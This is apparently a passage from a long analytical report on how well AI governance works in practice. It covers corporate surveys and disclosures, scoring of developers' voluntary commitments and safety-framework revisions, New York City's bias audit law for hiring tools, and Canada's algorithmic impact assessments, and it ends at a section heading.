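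The share of companies that "have AI governance" depends heavily on the survey question. EY's 98% figure counts companies that had a policy. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, surveyed more than 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals in four countries, and only 25% reported a "fully implemented" governance programme (AI, Data & Analytics Network, *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*). Deloitte, another large accounting firm, asked 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries about agents, and 21% reported a "mature" governance model (GRC Report, *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*). A company with a policy but no full programme or mature model can truthfully be counted only in EY's figure. "Mature" also has no fixed meaning, so respondents applied their own standards.

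Three months later, EY itself asked a stricter question and found a far lower figure. For *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), EY and the research company Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their organisation's agents. Only 6% had all three, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). EY also found that 99% of the organisations had dealt with at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. That category is too broad to measure harm because it combines averted mistakes with serious losses. The link between controls and savings in EY's headline may also reflect a selection effect, since well-run organisations are likely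 to have both good controls and lower costs.

Survey results depend on who is asked as much as on how the questions are worded. In a survey of just over 200 professionals by PEX Network, a business association, 43% of organisations had an AI governance policy and 25% were still introducing one, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*. EY found that 98% had a formal policy, but all of its respondents worked for large listed companies, whose legal departments and shareholders ask for such policies. Both samples are small. Even if EY had picked its 202 respondents at random, its estimate that 47% would report bypassed governance would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

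Answers also depend on the respondent's job. Earlier in 2026, IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior executives who make decisions about technology. Two-thirds of them said they had to answer for AI systems they could not realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. A finance director at one of their companies might know only that the board has assigned responsibility for these systems, and would therefore report that everything is in order.

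Executives may not be able to judge the quality of their companies' AI controls. EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries and asked them to match the right controls to five AI risks. Only 12% got this right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%, according to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*. It is much easier to know that the company has a policy, so executives' answers are more reliable about whether controls exist than about whether they are any good.

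Asking about specific events partly avoids this problem. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from another accounting firm, found that 78% of 950 senior leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That question measures confidence about a hypothetical audit, and Grant Thornton has a commercial interest in selling such audits. The same survey asked whether companies had tested a plan for responding to AI failures, and only one in five had, as Recamara reported in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. This is better evidence about whether oversight operates, because it concerns something companies have done rather than how confident their leaders feel.

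Two further surveys concern how companies review their AI projects. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of technology executives, reports that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. If other large companies are similar, nearly all of them could have a policy and half of these projects could still escape it. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. This is modest evidence that reviews operate, because a purely symbolic review would not delay projects, but it does not show whether the delayed projects became safer.

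### What companies disclose

Studies of company documents avoid most of these problems because anyone can recheck the documents, but they depend on what companies choose to publish. The largest such study, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors worldwide. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management support the project because they want to compare how companies in their portfolios govern AI. They would like companies to disclose more, so they too have an interest in results that show a gap.

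The study found that 43.7% of the companies publicly described an AI strategy and 40% reported that a board or committee oversaw AI. The figures were much lower for measures closer to daily work. Only 13% aligned their strategy with a formal governance framework, and 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. While 31% claimed to have a staff training programme, only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

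Impact assessments would be evidence that an accountability mechanism operates, because somebody has to carry them out. But 72% of the companies reported no impact assessment for AI. Of those that did, 7% reported one on human rights, or roughly 2% of all the companies.

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* finds that 77 of 200 technology companies (38%) publish ethical AI principles, even though AI is closer to their business than to that of most other companies. Oracle, Spotify and Uber are among those that do not. Only 24 of the 200 explain how they govern AI internally. Principles are easy to write and don't commit anyone to specific action, so they are very little evidence that an oversight structure exists. An explanation of internal governance is evidence of one if it names the people who review AI systems and describes what they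 can do.

The Alliance's headline finding is that none of the 200 companies discloses the results of its human rights impact assessments. In its detailed findings, however, the Alliance reports that companies claiming to carry out suitable assessments "rarely" disclosed their scope or results. An assessment Microsoft commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement came close to meeting the Alliance's demanding standard.

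The number of companies publishing AI principles for the first time also fell, from 19 in 2024 to nine in 2025. The Alliance takes this as a sign that momentum is fragile. It could also mean that the willing companies have already published theirs and the remaining ones are the least interested.

Many more of the largest US companies now disclose that their boards oversee AI. EY reviewed disclosures by the Fortune 100, the hundred US companies with the highest revenue. The share that publicly named AI as a subject of board oversight rose from 16% in EY's 2024 report to 48% in the next one, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and four in ten assigned AI to a board committee. Some of these boards probably began overseeing AI between the two reports, but others may already have been doing so and only started to disclose it. The rise in disclosure may therefore overstate the rise in oversight.

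### Why both can be accurate

Suppose the directors of the hardware chain approve an AI policy, put it on the staff intranet and make the audit committee responsible for AI risk, but the chain publishes nothing about this. Its finance director would truthfully answer yes to both the EY and IBM surveys. A researcher who searched the chain's public documents would correctly record that it discloses no AI oversight.

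The chain could have good reasons not to publish its policy. No law requires it to, and the fear of lawsuits that leads companies to keep reviews confidential also discourages publication. An impact assessment is especially risky to publish because it lists the people the tool may harm. This may be why the figures are so much lower for assessments than for strategies, which mostly contain good news.

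The surveys and the document studies also cover different companies. EY surveyed only large US companies and IBM only employers with at least 1,000 staff, whereas the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO included a far wider range of countries and industries. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Fortune 100 are bigger than nearly all the companies in IBM's survey, yet fewer than half of them disclosed board oversight of AI, compared with 98% in IBM's survey. Location and timing may explain part of that difference, since IBM ran its survey later and outside the US.

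The surveys could still be wrong about how much oversight there is. If a company has a policy that nobody reads, its executives will still say that it has one, and its website will still not mention it. Readers of public documents can't distinguish such decoupling from careful work that a company doesn't publish. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare executives' answers with dated minutes and review records from the same companies and see how many of the policies anyone had used, which none of these studies did.

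### The White House commitments of 2023

The developers of the best-known AI models publish more than most companies, and some have made promises specific enough to check. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Under these commitments, which are separate from the 2026 accord with President Trump, the companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders try to make models misbehave, to protect models from theft, and to report what models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence.

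The commitments include no criteria for fulfilling them, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company received one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. To receive the point for empowering its safety staff, for example, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

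The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything about how they kept their commitments. Withholding information is easiest to justify for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so companies can publish something useful without revealing much. The average of 17% is good evidence that outsiders can't check the security commitment, but weak evidence that companies neglect it.

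Points can also be misleading. All 16 companies received one for joining a forum where companies share information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Membership is easy to prove, but it doesn't show that any company shared information. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

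The scoring also favours companies that publish a lot. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights. A company with excellent reports and careless security would therefore score higher than one with poor reports and careful security. The 53% is best read as the share of indicators for which companies offered public proof.

In terms of the four levels, most points show that a practice or structure exists, while published safety test results show that it operates. The indicator for safety teams comes closest to measuring influence on decisions because it covers authority, and only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, received that point. The study cannot show that the commitments caused any of this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report what they changed.

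### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A score of this kind describes a company's documents on one date, but developers keep rewriting them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how much of this rewriting developers disclose. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 frontier developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare.

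Zhu divided each framework into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is (for example, by replacing "must" with "may"), what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

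There were three possible answers. The explanation could announce the change, announce it partially, or not mention it at all. A partial announcement names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the substance or direction of the change. A statement that "procedural commitments changed" would be partial. Developers had published explanations for eight of the 12 pairs, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partially announced, which gives two rates:

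- Lenient rate: 118 / 392 = 30%
- Strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

The other four pairs belong to xAI. It published no explanations, so it has no rate, and its revisions are harder to follow than those of any developer with a high rate.

Zhu also found that 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too. Developers were more likely to stay silent about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one (70% compared with 52% on the strict measure).

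Google DeepMind, for example, removed a number from one of its thresholds. The earlier version described AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an illustration. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the threshold has been reached, and easier for the company to say it has not.

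The exact percentages deserve some caution. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the first coding, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently, and they included Anthropic's own framework. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the developer had announced. Their strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. Counting each section of a framework once, however many commitments changed in it, makes a larger difference, lowering the strict rate from 64% to 49%.

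A developer may also delete a promise to run a test but still run it, or leave the promise in place but skip the test, so changes in commitments don't show whether conduct changed. Zhu's rates therefore belong to the first level. They measure whether outsiders can tell which rules exist, which a forum needs to know before it can judge whether the company followed them. A reader could still find "silent" changes by comparing both versions word by word.

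A redline is a copy of the document with every edit marked, so readers don't have to find the changes themselves. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. Zhu checked one in full and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which were silent on the strict measure in the summaries published alongside it. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for changes, and the EU Code of Practice requires a log of how and why the framework changed, but a general summary can satisfy both. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. There are too few cases to judge the law, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

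### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic made the largest and most disputed change to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised in the policy not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Version 3.0 largely dropped that promise. Anthropic's chief scientist said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if Anthropic stopped alone, other companies would soon build the same models, perhaps with less care, and the public would be no safer.

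In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, the panel that reviews the company's content decisions, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted the central safeguard" of its policy. The essay cites this as evidence that companies enforce their own rules only when it is convenient. The general point is strong, because a promise to stop matters only when a company would lose something by stopping, and the most likely loss was always ground to competitors. If that is enough reason to withdraw the promise, outsiders could never have relied on it.

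The new policy is weaker, but it may describe Anthropic's intentions more accurately. If the company had already decided that it would not stop alone, keeping the old text would have misled readers. Whether the chief scientist's argument justifies the change depends on how much a pause by one leading developer would slow down the others or persuade governments to act, and neither side offers evidence on that.

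The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Zhu found that Anthropic publicly explained the central change, a loosening of its unilateral commitments, at length, but many smaller changes were much less visible. The revision weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26, for a total of 86 material changes. The announcement fully identified 28 of the 86 changes, partially identified 31 and did not mention 27. Anthropic published no redline showing how this revision differed from the previous version.

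One of the unmentioned changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Another moved the commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and the announcement did not direct readers to it. Anthropic published four versions of that document between December 2025 and July 2026 and has withdrawn the first three. It still publishes a log of the changes between versions, but outsiders can no longer check the log against the old texts. None of these documents shows whether Anthropic has since released a model that it would have held back under the old policy. Finding that out would take an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal records.

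## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Evidence from surveys and company documents depends on what companies choose to disclose, but New York City requires some disclosure for one use of AI. Since 5 July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software. Few employers have published an audit, and because of how the law defines its scope, it is nearly impossible to tell how many of the others are breaking it.

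### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors.

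The law can therefore cover the same software at one employer but not at another. The hardware chain passes only the highest scorers to a recruiter, so the law would probably cover its tool if it were hiring in New York. If the chain instead showed recruiters every CV and told them to treat the score as one factor among several, it could decide that the law no longer applied. It would not need anyone's approval, and applicants would have no formal way to challenge the decision.

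An employer that considers itself covered must have the tool audited before using it and every year after that. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it could miss the hardware chain's problem with older applicants. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, but the law places the duty on the employer because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

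The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, but does not have to send it to the city, which keeps no central register. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. *NYC Local Law 144*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, adds that candidates should learn what data the tool uses, how long the employer keeps the data, and how to request an alternative process. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the candidate to an alternative.

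Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, a year of non-compliance would cost at most $547,500 per tool. The Department mostly waits for complaints, and applicants cannot sue under the law.

Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. An employer whose tool selects white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants complies by publishing that fact, and may continue to use the tool. In Bovens's terms, the Department can punish an employer for failing to give an account of its tool, but not for the bias the account reveals. Other laws, which other agencies enforce, still prohibit discrimination. Local Law 144 was meant to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, so that employers would buy fairer ones.

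### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women:

- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 45 / 100 = 0.45
- Impact ratio for women: 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

Under the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intends it to. This is a rule of thumb, so a lower ratio may lead to scrutiny but does not prove unlawful discrimination, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a case. The tool in this example meets the threshold, although Local Law 144 does not require it to.

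When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the hardware chain, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is then 0.96, which is close to parity. But if the chain considers only the top tenth of applicants, and 13% of the men and 7% of the women score that high, the ratio at the cut-off the chain uses is 0.54.

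Missing data can change the result just as much. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. Suppose the first example also included 60 applicants of unknown sex, and the tool selected 30 of them. If those 30 were all men and the 30 it rejected were all women, the tool selected 80 of 130 men and 45 of 130 women, and the impact ratio for women is 0.56, well below four-fifths. In the opposite case, it selected 75 of 130 women and 50 of 130 men, and the ratio for men is 0.67. Both cases are extreme, but the auditor would publish 0.90 in either.

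### Null compliance

Early searches turned up very few audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that the trade publication Cybersecurity Law Report had found five companies' results by mid-September 2023. Academic researchers had found audits from 14 employers a month earlier, which suggests that the audits were hard to locate.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers for corrections. They confirmed 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

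These percentages are not compliance rates, because some of the 391 employers had no duty to publish anything. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may have posted the audit on a page the students missed. It may also have emailed its notices to candidates, which the law allows, but the students would not have seen them because they didn't apply for jobs. Less innocently, the employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, or may have wrongly decided that it is exempt. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and hidden them.

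Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no disclosure and outsiders cannot tell whether the law required one. An employer in this category may or may not have broken the law. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they don't know how many employers the law covers.

Asking the employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had missed. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs, and the researchers had added employers they already knew from their earlier search. The share among all New York employers could therefore well be lower than 5%.

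Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these published reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers have a strong reason to hide bad results, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, or an applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio against them. A lawsuit can cost far more than the city's penalties, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to withhold the results and risk the penalties. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. In these auditors' experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

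### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for their paper *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap does not show how many companies were in violation, because much of this software may fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

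In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell study's finding of nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Employers therefore do publish some unfavourable results, though they may hide the worst.

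Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several audits more applicants had unknown details than known ones. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest impact ratio each group could have had. They assumed that everyone with missing details belonged to that group, and that the tool had rejected them all (for the lowest ratio) or selected them all (for the highest). In the example above, which has 60 unknown applicants, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31.

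On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the true share is almost certainly lower. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that people with missing details had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else. Both figures indicate how often a published ratio above 0.8 leaves open the possibility that the true ratio is below 0.8, rather than how many tools are biased.

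The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios for very small groups can vary widely by chance. In the Cornell study, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people. As a result, the audits provide the least information about some of the groups most exposed to discrimination.

The source of the data is another weakness. When an employer has too few records from real applicants, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. If the function draws everyone's score in the same way, a large enough sample will show ratios close to 1 however the actual tool scores applicants. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

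Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, which the law allows auditors to pool from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it also lets an employer publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had separately posted reports with matching results for tools from the vendor HireVue. If one employer accepts half of all applicants and another accepts only the top 5%, a pooled ratio may not accurately describe either employer.

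Employers' audits are also hard to track over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped an audit, stopped using the tool or moved the report to another page. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, leaving the earlier version available only to people who had saved a copy.

### The auditors' experience

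*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists, conducted between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. Several blamed its narrow scope on lobbying by vendors and large employers. The researchers also read the 46 public comments on the city's draft rules from January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Companies wanted to keep the test, and the city did.

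Ben Fichter, co-founder of the audit firm ConductorAI, said many employers were arguing that their tool did not entirely replace human decisions, according to NYSSCPA (2024), a New York accountants' society. That argument is incomplete even under the narrow rule, which also covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other criterion.

Auditors who did get work often struggled to obtain data. Their clients were employers, but vendors held the records and the law did not require them to share them with auditors. Some vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. The city also gave little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. Others reported that people in the industry guessed applicants' sex or race from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client with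 no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The interviewees disagreed about what made an auditor independent. Some advised clients on how to fix their tools and saw no conflict in also auditing those tools, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. In a few early cases, another department of the same employer conducted the audit. Employers also choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement researchers have tested in experiments in other industries.

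These accounts are good evidence of how an audit can go wrong, because the people describing the weaknesses would have earned more by hiding them. However, they don't reliably show how often audits go wrong. The researchers invited 42 people, and some firms with published audits declined. Many interviewees also sold advice on AI governance and would benefit from a broader law.

### The State Comptroller's audit

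In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was ineffective. The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. City & State (2026) reported that the Comptroller's office has also reviewed how city agencies govern their own AI.

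The Department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the Department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although it had arranged to get technical help from that office.

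The difference between one and 17 shows that the Department's review was superficial, but not how common violations are. The Comptroller counted potential violations, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the Department took their names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. They were the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. Neither review covered the far larger number of employers that had not published an audit.

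The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by phoning 311, the city's public information line, with concerns about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the Department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The Department had received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, because real complaints may have been lost in the same way. Applicants are also less likely to complain when an employer breaks the rule on notices, because they may not know that a tool scored them.

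In its response, the Department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help and stronger reviews of published audits. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the Comptroller had identified, so nobody has established how many were real.

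The Department's argument about non-compliance is weak because it had hardly looked for it. Its legal powers are less clear. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it could but rarely did. The Department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each, which supports the Comptroller's finding, and anyone can check a public web page.

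In 2026 the Department became more aggressive under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The Department now has more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which recommends that employers list their hiring tools.

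These are signs of greater capacity and intent, but they are not penalties under Local Law 144. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare up to mid-2025, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to take that as a sign of low risk.

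### Avoidance and the effect on discrimination

The law may have influenced some employers that never published an audit. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. This is evidence of a changed decision, the third level of effect. But it is one unverified statement among 26 replies, so it shows that this can happen, not how often.

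An employer can also avoid the law while keeping its tool by telling recruiters to weigh the score less heavily. Busy recruiters may still interview the applicants at the top of the list, so the score would affect hiring much as before, even though official policy treats it as one factor among several. This gap between policy and practice would be a form of decoupling, which researchers could detect only by comparing scores with interview invitations.

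Abandoning a tool does not necessarily reduce discrimination. If the hardware chain gave up its software, recruiters would read the CVs themselves, and they might be fairer or less fair than the software. If they were less fair, more people could unfairly miss out on jobs even though fewer biased tools were in use. Local Law 144 requires no figures on human reviewers' decisions, so applicants and researchers cannot compare them with the software's.

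Tracking the published ratios over time would not solve this. Suppose the average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.92 in two years. Vendors might have improved their tools, but employers with bad results might also have stopped publishing, or auditors might have switched to more flattering data. Even a real improvement in the ratios might not change who gets the jobs. No comparable set of audits exists from before July 2023 either. The available studies therefore cannot show whether discrimination rose or fell.

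### An audit market and new data

The best argument for the law is that it created a market for bias audits of hiring software. Few people sold these audits before 2023 because no law required them; Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in their collection. Some vendors commissioned audits though the law did not require them to, presumably because customers wanted them. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said the law gave clients a reason to discuss how they used AI, improve their records and, in some cases, buy help with wider governance. One compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

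Wright and colleagues consider this the most likely way for the law to change hiring, because it makes employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. That is plausible, though the evidence comes mainly from people who sell the audits. One auditor said that some clients denied bad results at first and later accepted them. An employer that has accepted a problem can at least press its vendor to fix it, but none of the studies report how many did.

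The data are a firmer achievement. Researchers found the random scores, the missing applicants and the repeated results only because employers had to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues have released their collection in a form that others can analyse, and they propose a central register, permanent copies of old audits and a standard format. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool produces, such as a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove much of the null compliance, since an employer could no longer exempt itself by describing how its recruiters use the tool, but it would also force some employers to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect their decisions.

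Legislators have so far taken up only parts of this. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices without audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to Washington Legal Foundation. Employers will therefore still have a reason to commission tests, but they will not have to publish the results.

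## Government registers, impact assessments and official audits

Researchers could not tell which New York employers were breaking the bias audit law because they did not know which ones used a covered tool. Governments should find it easier to oversee their own agencies, since they can order them to list their AI systems, assess the risks and open their records to auditors, but few have done so. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of them required agencies to report their uses to a central register, and ten more had voluntary registers.

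### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has required impact assessments for longer than most countries. The requirement covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone receives a benefit (Government of Canada, 2025). Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses such a system, publish the results, and follow the rules for the system's impact level.

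The assessment is an online questionnaire, which the department first completes when it starts designing the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The questions that carry the most points are about the system's data (up to 55) and its effects on people's rights, health and income (up to 52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and how clients can challenge a decision.

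If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. Suppose a system that sorts disability claims scores 92 points for risk:

- Without the deduction: 92 / 169 = 54%, which is Level III
- With the deduction: (92 × 0.85) / 169 = 46%, which is Level II

The level determines how much checking the system needs. The main differences are these:

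| Impact level | Score | Expert review before use | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | Not required | The system may make it |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may make it |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At every level the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give clients a way to challenge decisions. It repeats the assessment just before launch, publishes that version, and updates it whenever the system's function or scope changes.

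The deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards, but it can also remove the requirement that a person make the decision. In the example, 62 mitigation points would allow the system to decide disability claims on its own, while 61 would not. Departments score themselves, so one that is close to the threshold has a reason to be generous. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. On risk questions, a department that knows little about a vendor's software can therefore end up with a lower impact level than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

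### Published assessments and systems in use

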